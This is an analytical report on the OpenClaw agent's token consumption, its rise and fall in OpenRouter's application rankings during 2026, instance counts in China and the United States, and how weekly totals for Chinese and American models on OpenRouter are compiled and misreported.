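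*Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) describes a far bigger system, a commercial platform with more than 10,000 graphics processors that runs open-weight models such as GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for agents. The median call had 70,026 input tokens and 188 output tokens. The platform serves many kinds of agents, so these figures aren't specific to OpenClaw either, but they suggest that contexts of this size are ordinary for agents on Chinese models.

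These measurements allow a better check of the March claims than assumed figures do. TMTPost put a heavy user's consumption at up to 50 million tokens a day. That would be about 710 calls at the platform's median of 70,026 tokens per call, or about 325 at the TraceLab average. A thousand calls a day would need about 70 million tokens at the median and 154 million at the TraceLab average.

In the TraceLab logs, a user's request led to an average of 10.8 tool calls. Each model call produced an average of 1.2 tool calls, so one request took about nine model calls, which is within APIYI's range of five to ten for an email task. At that rate, a user would have to send about 110 requests to cause a thousand model calls. Requests varied widely, with some leading to more than a hundred tool calls and others to none.

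*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) comes closest to measuring OpenClaw's daily use. The paper analyzes 24 hours of activity in three working applications, including an "Openclaw-like agent". That agent had 2,386 sessions, compared with 35,037 for a coding agent and 141,376 for an agent that answers questions by searching. Across the three, sessions were idle for far longer than they were active. Overhead from managing the agents, including instructions added by the harness and extra model calls, took up a considerable part of both context and computing.

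The number of sessions can differ from the number of instances, because one user can open several sessions in a day and an unused instance might not open any. Users of one company's OpenClaw-like product may also behave differently from people who install the original on a home computer.

None of these sources measured calls per day across a representative set of OpenClaw instances, so the "hundreds or thousands" in the March reports is still not based on such a measurement. A representative count would require logs from installations chosen regardless of how heavily people use them, including forgotten ones. No single vendor could compile it from its own records, because OpenClaw runs on users' own machines and connects to many vendors.

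### What users wrote about cost

In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what OpenClaw's users said about it on Reddit. They searched for the program's current name and two former names and collected 1,100,308 posts and comments written between 31 January and 26 April 2026, which includes the height of the craze in China. A language model picked out 187,479 that described the writer's own experience. GPT-5 mini then labelled each post with the value at stake, such as affordability or privacy, the part of the agent it concerned, and whether the writer's experience had supported that value. The main analysis covers 73,093 posts.

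About 23% of them were mainly about money or resources. Ma and colleagues classed 9,483 posts as resource accounting, which covers what a run consumes and what the vendor bills for it. Only 35.3% of these posts described a positive experience, the lowest share for any of the 18 parts of the agent. The 6,136 that did not make up 8.4% of the whole sample. Most posts were about other subjects, chiefly whether the agent worked and what it could do on its own.

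Some users objected to paying for work they hadn't requested. One user of Sonnet, a version of Claude, discovered that they were "paying Sonnet rates for 48 heartbeats a day". Forty-eight is the default, so this user had probably never changed the setting. Another complained that OpenClaw sent the full system prompt and skill definitions even when the message was just "hello". A third set an alert at 40,000 input tokens and tried to compact the conversation to below 20,000, but still saw more than 100,000 tokens sent with the message "test".

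The complaints closely match OpenClaw's documented behavior, so they are credible descriptions of what can happen, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens. Ma and colleagues identified the theme of unrequested work by reading 20 excerpts for each combination of value group and outcome they examined. They didn't count how many of the 6,136 dissatisfied posts concerned heartbeats or oversized prompts rather than high prices or exhausted allowances.

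Other users had made their spending predictable. One got more use of Claude from a $40 monthly GitHub Copilot subscription than from Claude team accounts for $100. Another said that agent-built applications had replaced ones that would have cost $20 to $200 a month. On flat-fee plans like these, an extra million tokens may add nothing to the bill until the user reaches the limit.

The labels are reasonably reliable for common categories. Human coders agreed with the model's labels at least 90% of the time in a sample of 400 posts, but they could see those labels while making their own, and the researchers had used the same posts to develop the categories. The bigger problem is that Reddit posts don't represent all users. People with shocking bills have more reason to post than people whose agents cost a few dollars a month. The study also counts posts rather than people, so an angry user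 who posts ten times is counted ten times. Reddit is blocked in mainland China, so the people who queued in Shenzhen are largely absent.

The experiments, by contrast, can isolate the effect of a harness or an add-on because they keep everything else the same, but only on problems chosen for having a checkable answer.

### Individual bills

Individual bills can reveal failures that a benchmark would not include, but they are often hard to check. Zheng and colleagues describe a simple OpenClaw query that should have used a few hundred tokens but used millions because the model kept fetching an entire file to compare it. They say the query cost as much as several hundred dollars, but don't identify the user, date or model.

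Parts of the story conflict with other evidence. An OpenClaw query on a standard installation can't take only a few hundred tokens, because the starting context alone is many times larger. The price is also doubtful. *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* lists Claude Fable, one of the most expensive models, at $10 per million tokens. At that rate, $300 would buy 30 million tokens, so "millions" would have to mean tens of millions. An agent that rereads a large file in a loop could use that many, but the anecdote is very weak evidence of what OpenClaw users pay.

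Hygaard's account of one permanently running assistant is more useful because it compares the same installation before and after a change. Better use of the cache cut its Claude API costs by 52%, though some of the saving may have come from correcting the misdirected heartbeat, a mistake other users may not have made. The case shows that changing settings alone can halve a bill, but a typical user may not save as much.

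Peter Steinberger's own token use is extremely high. At an engineering conference after he had moved to OpenAI, he joked that he had been "primarily constrained by tokens" the year before and had fixed that by joining the company. Because his employer sells tokens, he can run as many agents as he finds useful, and his usage shows how many tokens the software can use when someone else pays. Customers who pay for each token have a strong reason to turn off the heartbeat first.

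## OpenClaw's rank among applications on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's own ranking of applications supports the March reports. OpenClaw was first by a wide margin and sent between a fifth and a quarter of the platform's tokens. By December it had fallen to ninth, although its monthly token total was still about three-quarters of its late-March level.

### How OpenRouter counts an application's tokens

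According to OpenRouter's *App attribution*, OpenRouter identifies an application by the web address it sends in a header, a line of information attached to each request. Without that header, OpenRouter creates no page for the application and leaves its usage out of the rankings. Developers can also have a new application hidden from the public lists. The ranking therefore covers the largest public apps and agents that are, in OpenRouter's words, "opting into usage tracking".

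OpenClaw's developers opted in to the ranking on behalf of their users by having the agent add the address openclaw.ai to its requests to OpenRouter. The usage of anyone who connects the agent with an OpenRouter key therefore counts towards OpenClaw's total without the user doing anything else.

The ranking counts only tokens that pass through OpenRouter, so it understates usage more for some of OpenClaw's rivals than for OpenClaw. Claude Code's users, for example, can buy tokens directly from Anthropic. OpenClaw's first place on OpenRouter therefore doesn't show that it used more tokens than Claude Code overall.

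OpenRouter adds up the input and output tokens for each application. Its definition does not exclude text that the vendor reads from a cache, so an agent that resends a long history climbs the ranking even if most of that history costs its user very little. OpenRouter also warns that vendors divide text into tokens differently, so the same conversation can produce a higher count on one model than on another.

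### From near zero to a quarter of the platform

The most widely repeated figure for OpenClaw's rise comes from a chart published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z. a16z's *Charts of the Week* put OpenClaw at about 13% of all OpenRouter tokens after "just a two week period". Others give the same rise as six weeks. GPTProto's *In just six weeks, OpenClaw has captured an impressive 13%* (2026), a company's promotional post, names the data firm YipitData as the chart's source and reads off a value for each week:

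| Week beginning | OpenClaw's share of OpenRouter tokens |
|---|---|
| 22 December | 0 |
| 5 January | under 0.5% |
| 12 January | about 1.5% |
| 19 and 26 January | about 0.8% |
| 2 February | about 6.7% |
| 9 February | 13% |

Both durations fit these values. The six weeks start when OpenClaw first appears on the chart, and the two weeks start when its share begins to rise sharply.

The post is an unreliable source on the chart because it treats OpenClaw as a way of using Claude Code. It also puts OpenClaw's 13% share at about 180 billion tokens, which is probably a daily figure. That would imply a platform total of nearly 10 trillion tokens a week, and it fits the count that Futu carried in March, which averages about 270 billion tokens a day between 5 February and 5 March. If the figure were weekly, the whole platform would have handled only 1.4 trillion tokens a week, implausibly little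 next to the 20 trillion it handled in mid-March.

The near-zero start may be partly due to missing labels. OpenClaw's release notes for version 2026.2.1, released around 1 February, list the OpenRouter attribution headers as a new feature and thank the user alexanderatallah, whose name matches that of OpenRouter's co-founder. The chart rises steeply from the week of 2 February. Some OpenClaw traffic probably went through OpenRouter unlabelled in January, which would make the rise look more sudden than it was. But the new label can't explain most of the growth, because the count kept rising for two months afterwards.

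In early March the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI gave OpenClaw's total as 9.16 trillion tokens. At that point it hardly mattered whether this meant the past month or everything since launch, because OpenRouter had recorded so little before February. Later the difference became large. In May, Robo Rhythms' *Hermes Agent Just Took OpenClaw’s OpenRouter Top Spot* (2026) described 9.17 trillion as OpenClaw's "all-time" total, but OpenRouter's *App & Agent Rankings* (2026) had already shown 15.6 trillion in late March. A running total can't shrink. The usage chart in OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* (2026), the application's own page, has the heading "Last 30 days", and the totals behave accordingly:

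| Date in 2026 | OpenClaw's total | Daily rank | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | 13.7 trillion | 1 | OpenRouter |
| About 27 March | 15.6 trillion | – | OpenRouter |
| 11 May | 9.17 trillion | 2 | Robo Rhythms |
| About 23 May | 6.95 trillion | 2 | OpenRouter |
| About 2 September | 4.65 trillion | 8 | OpenRouter |
| After 17 October | 13.6 trillion | 9 | OpenRouter |
| About 4 December | 10.5 trillion | 9 | OpenRouter |

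QbitAI's figure is therefore almost certainly a monthly one.

On 23 March, OpenClaw ranked first among applications on OpenRouter with 13.7 trillion tokens, and the coding agent Kilo Code was second with 4.98 trillion. The gap was proportionally wider on the daily list, at 671 billion against 176 billion. OpenClaw had used 4.97 trillion tokens over the preceding week, up 71%.

Dividing that weekly figure by the platform's total gives OpenClaw's share. *China LLM usage tops US for fourth week* (Li, 2026) reported that OpenRouter processed 22.7 trillion tokens from 23 to 29 March, 11.2% more than the week before. The earlier week's total was therefore about 20.4 trillion, and OpenClaw's share of it was about 24%. The two periods may not match exactly, because OpenRouter's application list covers the latest seven days while Li's weeks run from Monday to Sunday. Using the total for 23 to 29 March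 instead, the share would be 22%. Li also cites unnamed analysts who put OpenClaw's contribution at about 20% at its peak.

OpenClaw was very probably OpenRouter's largest consumer of tokens in March. An application missing from the public list could have been larger only if it used more than a fifth of all the tokens on the platform, which is implausible for a private service.

### Overtaken in May

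OpenClaw's lead in tokens was widest in early April. Claw Times, a news site about AI agents, cited an analysis in which OpenClaw used 822 billion tokens a day, Kilo Code 302 billion and Claude Code 166 billion. Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from the New York laboratory Nous Research, used 64 billion.

On 10 May Hermes took first place, with 224 billion tokens a day to OpenClaw's 186 billion, Claw Times reported. Five weeks earlier, 224 billion would have ranked third. Hermes had since gained 160 billion tokens a day while OpenClaw had lost 636 billion, so the lead changed mostly because of OpenClaw's decline.

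Robo Rhythms linked Hermes's overtaking of OpenClaw to a large Hermes release on 7 May. The release may have helped, but most of OpenClaw's decline must have come earlier, because it averaged 306 billion tokens a day over the 30 days to 11 May, already far below the April level.

Users who moved to Hermes can't account for most of the missing tokens either, unless they used far fewer there. But *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, an article on the rivalry, mentions users who found that Hermes used more tokens than OpenClaw. Other possible causes include abandoned installations, cheaper heartbeat settings and users who switched to buying directly from a vendor. All of these would look the same in OpenRouter's totals.

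Hermes then grew enormously. On 26 May, it used 629 billion tokens and OpenClaw used 154 billion, according to *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use. What Does That Actually Mean?* (Captain Jack Smith, 2026). An agent can lead the ranking because it has many users, works unattended for long stretches, or wastes tokens.

Codesota's *Who burns the most on LLM inference* (2026) lists 139.8 billion tokens and 2.4 million requests for OpenClaw in a snapshot from 24 August, or about 58,000 tokens per request. Hermes and Claude Code both averaged about 98,000. Codesota calls its list a 30-day ledger, but OpenClaw's 30-day total was 4.65 trillion tokens in early September, so the OpenClaw entry almost certainly covers a single day. The average holds as long as the token and request counts cover the same day.

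OpenClaw's average of 58,000 tokens per call is not far above the 49,000 in the 30-call example, which came from another coding agent. At that average, the heavy user who TMTPost said used 50 million tokens a day would be making about 860 calls a day. The average doesn't show how many OpenClaw users came close to that.

### Ninth place with 10.5 trillion tokens

The latest total is 10.5 trillion tokens, with a daily rank of ninth, but its date needs checking because some copies of OpenRouter's page are labelled with the wrong month. One copy, showing 13.6 trillion tokens, is dated May but lists a model called DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, puts dates in its version names (others on the list end in 0423 and 0731), so the copy can't be from before 17 October.

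The 10.5 trillion version of OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* includes the same model. It lists 504 models used, up from 500 in the other version, which suggests it is the later of the two. Its archive date of 4 December is therefore credible.

OpenClaw's volume in December was 77% of its volume on 23 March, but the platform had grown much larger. According to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, the ten most-used models alone processed about 147 trillion tokens in a week in early December. That is more than seven times what the entire platform handled in a week in mid-March. Over 30 days, those ten models processed about 631 trillion tokens. OpenClaw's 10.5 trillion would be 1.7% of that, and its share of the whole platform must have been smaller.

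In a later version of OpenRouter's list, probably from the autumn, Kilo Code ranked third with 22.9 trillion tokens, behind Hermes with 52.9 trillion and Claude Code with 46.6 trillion. Kilo Code's total was well above the highest monthly total recorded here for OpenClaw, so OpenClaw would have lost its lead even if its usage had stayed at its March level.

OpenClaw's total also depends heavily on individual models. In the 13.6 trillion version, 6.29 trillion tokens came from Step 5 Preview, an early release from the Chinese company StepFun, but that had dropped to 3.03 trillion by the 10.5 trillion version. This drop accounts for the whole decline in OpenClaw's total, since usage of all other models combined rose slightly, from 7.3 to 7.5 trillion.

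Step 5 Preview could account for as much as 70% of OpenClaw's recovery since early September, in which its monthly total rose by about 9 trillion tokens to 13.6 trillion. Existing users trying a new model would be enough to cause such a jump, so it is weak evidence of new users.

### Instances in China and the United States

Token totals don't show where OpenClaw's users are, so journalists have relied on security companies that search the internet for running instances. On 12 March, CNBC's *Lobster buffet* (2026) reported, citing SecurityScorecard, that usage in China had passed usage in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine* (2026) gives SecurityScorecard's mid-March counts as 85,000 active instances in China and 48,900 in the United States.

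On 1 September, Semafor's *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (2026) reported that the United States now had more OpenClaw instances than China, and that a Chinese technology outlet had called OpenClaw a "relic of the past". Semafor attributed the decline largely to the difficulty of getting started with the software and the cost of tokens.

These reports don't contradict each other, because the balance changed over the summer. Bitsight's *Openclaw Products Global Footprint*, a security company's continually updated count, followed the change:

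| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 36,350 | 22,449 |
| Late July 2026 | 21,241 | 20,417 |
| Change | −42% | −9% |

The number of visible American instances was also falling, according to Bitsight. The United States caught up with China because China lost instances much faster. If that continued through August, it would explain Semafor's report.

All of these counts are incomplete. longform.social reports that another scanning company, Censys, found 63,070 instances on 31 March, less than half of what SecurityScorecard had counted in just two countries two weeks before. Scanners find machines that are reachable from the public internet, so they easily miss a Mac Mini behind a home router. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* also notes that many operators reportedly used a service from the network company Cloudflare that hides their instances. Censys found more visible instances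 in the United States than in any other country, followed by China and Singapore, and it attributes the distribution partly to where cloud providers have their servers.

This could bias the comparison between countries. China's one-click installations put many agents on cloud servers, where scanners may find them more easily than on home computers. Some of the summer decline could also come from owners who followed the official security warnings and closed off their instances but kept using them. Still, Bitsight's figures and the early wave of uninstalling in March both fit Semafor's account of a fading craze.

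OpenClaw's daily token use on OpenRouter fell by more than three-quarters between early April and 10 May. The timing doesn't fit well with the end of the Chinese craze as the cause, because Bitsight still found far more OpenClaw instances in China than in the United States in June. Chinese users could also buy tokens from the cloud company that hosted their agent. OpenRouter never counted those tokens, so a drop in their use wouldn't have lowered its totals.

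An April column in the Taipei Times (2026) predicted that the consumer craze would probably burn out because the software was too glitchy and awkward for most people, but that it could leave greater demand for tokens. OpenClaw's monthly token total on OpenRouter was near its lowest when Semafor reported the end of the craze, and had more than doubled by late autumn.

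## Chinese models' share of OpenRouter traffic

Chinese models have led American ones on OpenRouter in most weeks since February 2026, and by late November their reported volume was nearly six times as large. OpenClaw probably contributed a lot to their lead in February and March, but it uses far too few tokens to explain the lead in November. Kimi K2.5 was already missing from the nine most-used models by the third week of March.

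### The weekly totals

Each week, news outlets add up the tokens processed by the leading models in OpenRouter's ranking, grouped by the models' country of origin. The table gives these totals in trillions of tokens. A "≈" marks a value calculated from the percentage change reported for the following week.

| Week in 2026 | Chinese models | US models | Whole platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–15 February | 4.12 | 2.94 | – |
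| 16–22 February | 5.16 | 2.7 | – |
| 2–8 March | 4.19 | 3.63 | – |
| 9–15 March | 4.69 | 3.294 | ≈16.9 |
| 16–22 March | 7.359 | ≈2.95 | 20.4 |
| 23–29 March | 9.857 | 3.007 | 22.7 |
| 30 March–5 April | 12.96 | 3.03 | 27 |
| 6–12 April | ≈5.83 | ≈4.07 | – |
| 13–19 April | 4.441 | 4.908 | 20.6 |
| 7–13 September | 61.2 | 21.8 | 127 |
| 21–27 September | 62.22 | 14.2 | – |
| 5–11 October | 86.74 | 18.97 | 172 |
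| 16–22 November | 111.16 | 19.21 | 210 |

The figures in the first three rows circulated in the press at the time. Li reported the totals for 23–29 March, and *China's AI Models Just Overtook the US in Usage* (2026), a post on a personal blog, gives the totals for the following week. The November figures come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

Some reports gave the Chinese total for 2–8 March as 41.9 trillion tokens. That figure has a misplaced decimal point, since all of OpenRouter processed only about 16.9 trillion tokens the following week.

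Sources also disagree about the American total for 16–22 March, although Chinese models were far ahead by either count. Lv (2026), in *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage*, put it at 3.536 trillion tokens, a rise of 7.3%. AI Large-Model Wave and Transformation Guide's *Chinese AI Models Overtake US in Call Volume for Three Weeks* reports a fall of 10.3%, which gives 2.95 trillion. Li's figures for the next week imply the same 2.95 trillion, so the lower number is probably the one that fits the series. Lv may have counted one more American model.

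Chinese models lost their lead in April, apparently for two weeks. Coinlive reported that US models were ahead in the week of 13–19 April, for the first time in nearly two months. Yicai Global counted the week to 22 November as the 30th in a row with Chinese models ahead, so the streak began in the week of 27 April to 3 May. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) counted 7–13 September as the 20th week, which gives the same start. Chinese models therefore can't have been ahead in the week of 20–26 April, although this is inferred from the streak, not taken from a reported total.

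US models probably also regained first place earlier, in the last week of February. Chinese models had led in mid-February, but Wallstreetcn's *For three consecutive weeks, the usage of domestic models has surpassed that* (2026) counted 16–22 March as the third week of a Chinese lead, so that streak must have started on 2 March. A US lead in late February would fit Coinlive's "nearly two months".

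### What the totals leave out

Coinlive's April report gives enough detail to check how the outlets count. It lists four Chinese models among the nine most used that week: DeepSeek V3.2 with 1.28 trillion tokens, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro with 1.15 trillion, and MiniMax's M2.5 and M2.7 with 1.05 trillion and 0.961 trillion. These add up to 4.441 trillion, exactly the figure it gives for Chinese models as a whole, so that figure leaves out any Chinese model ranked below ninth.

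The late-March figures follow the same pattern. Li gives 9.857 trillion tokens for all Chinese models and 9.82 trillion for the six in the top nine. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) also measures shares of the "top-9 token volume", so OpenRouter's public data probably names only about nine models each week.

This is why the Chinese and American totals don't add up to the platform's total. Together they made up 45% of all tokens in 13–19 April and 62% in the week to 22 November. The rest went to models further down the list, some of them certainly Chinese, so dividing the Chinese total by the platform's total gives only a minimum for the Chinese share. That minimum was 28% in 9–15 March, 48% in the first week of April, 22% two weeks later and 53% in late November.

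The 61% figure for February has the same problem, because it is a share of the top ten models' tokens. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) presented it as a share of "total token consumption", and AIgazine likewise wrote that most activity on OpenRouter went through Chinese models. In 9–15 March, the models in the two national totals accounted for 47% of the platform's tokens. If the top ten accounted for about half in late February, the Chinese models among them had roughly 30% of all tokens. Other Chinese models would add to that, but probably not enough to reach 61%.

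Counting only the top models also distorts the growth rates. In the week to 22 November, the Chinese total fell by 6.7%, or about 8 trillion tokens, even though the leading DeepSeek model gained about 9 trillion and the next two Chinese models barely changed. Most likely, one or more Chinese models dropped out of the top nine, which removed their entire volume from the total. Models entering the count can also inflate growth. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports that Chinese usage rose by 51% in 5–11 October, or about 29 trillion tokens, while the whole platform grew by only 6 trillion. Some of those tokens must have come from models that the outlets had not counted the week before, or from users who left such models.

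Anonymous models make the totals even less certain. Developers sometimes test a model on OpenRouter under an invented name. One such model, Space Bunny Alpha, appeared in late September and processed nearly 14 trillion tokens in less than a week, according to *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung* (陈, 2026). Outside testers suspected it came from MiniMax, but neither MiniMax nor OpenRouter had confirmed this, so the Chinese total of 62.22 trillion excluded it. Including it would have raised the total to about 76 trillion.

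*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) provides a better measure for 2025 because it uses OpenRouter's own records and could include every model. It classes a model as Chinese if its developer was in China, Taiwan or Hong Kong. Between November 2024 and November 2025, Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13% of weekly tokens, ranging from 1.2% to nearly 30%. The minimum of 53% in November 2026 is about four times that average.

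American models' reported token total rose more than sixfold between mid-February and late November, but the platform grew faster. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts the platform's volume at 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Over the same period, the share of tokens sent by agents rose from 19% to 79%. Most of the tokens that Chinese models gained were therefore new traffic, much of it from agents, rather than traffic that American models had lost.

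### How much of the rise came from OpenClaw

In early March, OpenClaw's users reportedly ran Kimi K2.5, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 more than any other models on OpenRouter. All three are Chinese, so OpenClaw's growth must have raised Chinese models' total traffic, but the size of the increase is harder to establish.

Weekly token usage of Chinese models rose from 4.69 trillion to 7.359 trillion in the week of 16–22 March, an increase of about 2.7 trillion. In roughly the same week, OpenClaw used 4.97 trillion tokens, 71% more than the week before, an increase of about 2.1 trillion. Even if all of OpenClaw's additional tokens went to Chinese models, they would account for only about three-quarters of the Chinese increase.

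The inputs are right, but the limit of three-quarters doesn't hold, partly because of an anonymous model called Hunter Alpha, which Digital Applied (2026) identifies as a test version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro. Wallstreetcn's total for 16–22 March counts the test and official versions together as MiMo-V2-Pro. If the outlets left Hunter Alpha out of the previous week's 4.69 trillion tokens because nobody knew it was Chinese, some of the apparent growth comes from newly counting a model that was already in use. If the omitted traffic was 0.6 trillion tokens, the real rise in Chinese models' traffic would be the same size as OpenClaw's growth, and the calculation would allow OpenClaw to explain all of it.

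The calculation also leaves out people who switch models. If OpenClaw's users moved a trillion tokens of work from Claude to MiMo-V2-Pro, the Chinese total would rise by a trillion while OpenClaw's total stayed the same. OpenClaw's contribution to the Chinese rise can therefore exceed its own growth, even if the figures are exact.

Comparing OpenClaw with the whole platform avoids both problems. According to AI Large-Model Wave and Transformation Guide, the platform's weekly traffic grew by 20.7%, or 3.5 trillion tokens, to 20.4 trillion. OpenClaw's growth equaled 59% of that increase. The growth rate comes from a weak source, though the 20.4 trillion agrees with Li's figures, and the OpenClaw and platform figures may cover weeks that are a day apart. Even so, OpenClaw was very probably the main reason the platform grew that week. This comparison can't show how much of the growth went to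 Chinese models.

OpenClaw traffic may have put Chinese models ahead of American ones in early March. The Chinese lead in 2–8 March was only 0.56 trillion tokens, while OpenClaw had averaged about 1.9 trillion a week over the preceding month. If two-thirds of that ran on the leading Chinese models and one-third on the leading American ones, then without OpenClaw the Chinese total would have been 1.27 trillion lower and the American total 0.63 trillion lower, putting the US slightly ahead. The true split is unknown, but two-thirds is a reasonable guess because the three models most used with OpenClaw were all Chinese.

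By the end of the year, OpenClaw hardly mattered to the national totals. Its latest monthly figure averages about 2.5 trillion tokens a week, equal to 2% of the 111 trillion that the leading Chinese models processed in a week in November. Without OpenClaw's direct traffic, Chinese models would still have led by about 90 trillion tokens. OpenClaw may have encouraged developers to build other agents, but token counts can't measure that.

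### Free models and new releases

OpenClaw alone can't explain the April lapse either. Chinese models' weekly total fell by 8.5 trillion tokens between the first week of April and 13–19 April. OpenClaw was using 822 billion tokens a day in early April, or less than 6 trillion a week, so even losing all its users at once would not have caused a fall that large.

A better explanation is that a few new models attracted a lot of traffic and quickly lost it. CCPIT's *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus, which was free, as the most-used model in the week of 30 March, with 4.6 trillion tokens. A preview version processed another 1.64 trillion, and together they made up nearly half of the Chinese total. On the Saturday after its launch, Qwen3.6 Plus processed more than 1.4 trillion tokens, a record for one model in one day. Two weeks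 later, neither version was in the top nine. MiMo-V2-Pro also fell, from 3.96 trillion tokens in late March to about 0.6 trillion in the second week of April.

Free models can also raise OpenClaw's token total. Someone who pays nothing per token has little reason to turn off heartbeats or shorten a conversation. Part of OpenClaw's peak in early April and of its later decline could therefore be an effect of free Chinese models rather than a cause of their growth.

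Free offers continued to change the ranking later in the year. The China consultancy Sinolytics attributes a roughly 150% jump in weekly token volume to free access to Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. New models attract users even when they aren't free. Aubakirova and colleagues found that usage rose sharply around major open-weight releases in 2025 and stayed higher after the first weeks. Tunguz also found that demand for open models jumped when new ones came out.

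Kimi K2.5 was the free offer most relevant to the March story. China Innovation Watch had reported that it became OpenClaw's free default after "version 1.30", at OpenClaw's expense. That number refers to version 2026.1.30, released on 30 January. NDTV (2026) quoted OpenClaw's announcement of the release, which included the line "Kimi K2.5 + Kimi Coding: run your claw for free".

The entry for that version in OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026) records that the developers added Kimi K2.5 to a model catalog and built in support for Kimi Coding. It doesn't mention a new default model or free terms. A changelog would normally include a change of default, so users probably had to select Kimi themselves, though free access gave them a good reason to do so.

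It is also unclear who paid for the free access. China Innovation Watch said OpenClaw did, but that would be a large expense for a free program. OpenClaw Newsletter (2026), a community bulletin, referred on 10 February to "NVIDIA's Kimi K2.5" and wrote that free access had made it OpenClaw's most-called model, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet. This suggests that Nvidia hosted the model and gave the tokens away, but the newsletter was summarizing a social media post and gave no terms. Tech Wire Asia reported that OpenClaw's founder had not commented publicly on the decision.

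If users got free tokens directly from Nvidia or Moonshot, those tokens never passed through OpenRouter and couldn't have inflated Kimi's total there. Kimi would then have been more popular with OpenClaw's users than OpenRouter's ranking shows, partly because it was free.

Other coding tools also contributed to the early growth. Kilo Code, the second-largest application on OpenRouter in March, offered Kimi K2.5 free for a week (*We're Making Kimi K2.5 Free For One Week*). Gülen attributes the February rise of MiniMax M2.5 mainly to coding. M2.5 processed 2.45 trillion tokens in one week, more than OpenClaw's average weekly total across all models at the time. Most of M2.5's traffic may well have come from outside OpenClaw.

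### Which Chinese models led

No Chinese developer kept the lead for long until the autumn:

| Week in 2026 | Most-used Chinese model | Trillions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Late February | MiniMax M2.5 | 2.45 |
| 23–29 March | Xiaomi MiMo-V2-Pro | 3.96 |
| 30 March–5 April | Alibaba Qwen3.6 Plus (free) | 4.6 |
| 13–19 April | DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.28 |
| 7–13 September | Tencent Hy4 preview | 16.8 |
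| 21–27 September | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.6 |
| 5–11 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41 |
| 16–22 November | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 | 65 |

The top Chinese model did not always rank first overall. In the week of 7–13 September, Tencent's model was behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which had 18.2 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek now accounts for most of the Chinese models' traffic on OpenRouter. The version of V4.1 Flash that it released in October already ranked first in the week to 25 October, with 33.6 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). That version's weekly volume nearly doubled over the next four weeks. In the week to 22 November, it and the previous version together processed 80.4 trillion tokens, which was 72% of the Chinese total and 38% of all tokens on OpenRouter. Much of this volume is repeated text. In September,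 about 90% of the tokens that V4.1 Flash processed were cache reads, which fits a model that mostly serves agents.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was among OpenRouter's five most-used models in February, but no Kimi model was among the nine leading models that Lv's report lists for 16–22 March, when OpenClaw was by far the largest application. The Chinese models on that list came from Xiaomi, StepFun, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The claim that Kimi gained most from OpenClaw might have been defensible for early February, but it was out of date by the time the queue formed in Shenzhen or very soon after.

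The same was true in July. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese models held the top five places, and none was Moonshot's, although the company had just attracted wide attention with Kimi K3. By September, Moonshot and Z.ai were the only Chinese developers in OpenRouter's top ten for capability. Yicai Global named six Chinese models among the ten most used, but none was a Kimi model.

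Moonshot AI retired Kimi K2.5 from its own platform on 31 August and now recommends Kimi K3.1 Pro to OpenClaw users, though other companies can still host K2.5.

OpenRouter's ranking also misses some uses of Kimi. In March, users discovered that the American coding company Cursor had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Cursor admitted that it should have mentioned this. Tokens that programmers used with Composer 2 in Cursor wouldn't appear under Kimi's name on OpenRouter.

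### How much of the market OpenRouter covers

OpenRouter handles a small part of the world's AI traffic. Yicai Global points out that OpenRouter's figures exclude direct and cloud purchases, consumer apps, websites, and models that companies run on their own machines. Google's search summaries, for example, may use more tokens than most of the ranked models, but none of those tokens pass through OpenRouter.

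TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), a podcast summary from February, put OpenRouter at 1–2% of global token volume without explaining the estimate. *China's AI Models Just Overtook the US in Usage* allows a rough check by comparing an official Chinese figure of 140 trillion tokens a day with about 3 trillion on OpenRouter. OpenRouter's volume would equal about 2% of China's consumption and a smaller share of the world's. Both comparisons date from early 2026. OpenRouter was handling 30 trillion tokens a day by late November, so its share could have risen since, depending on how fast the rest of the market grew.

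OpenRouter's part of the market is not representative either. Developers who use only Claude or GPT can buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, while those who want to compare many open-weight models have more reason to use a marketplace. This probably exaggerates the Chinese share. On the other hand, the figures leave out nearly all use inside China. The Taipei Times column suggests that people cite OpenRouter anyway because so little of the market publishes any data.

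The ranking is better evidence of what developers choose when switching is easy, and many of those developers are American. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that Chinese models had received more than 30% of US companies' OpenRouter tokens in every week since 8 February, with a peak of 46%. The average was 11% over the previous twelve months and 4.5% in the first half of 2025. Because these figures cover US companies, Chinese customers choosing domestic models can't explain the increase.

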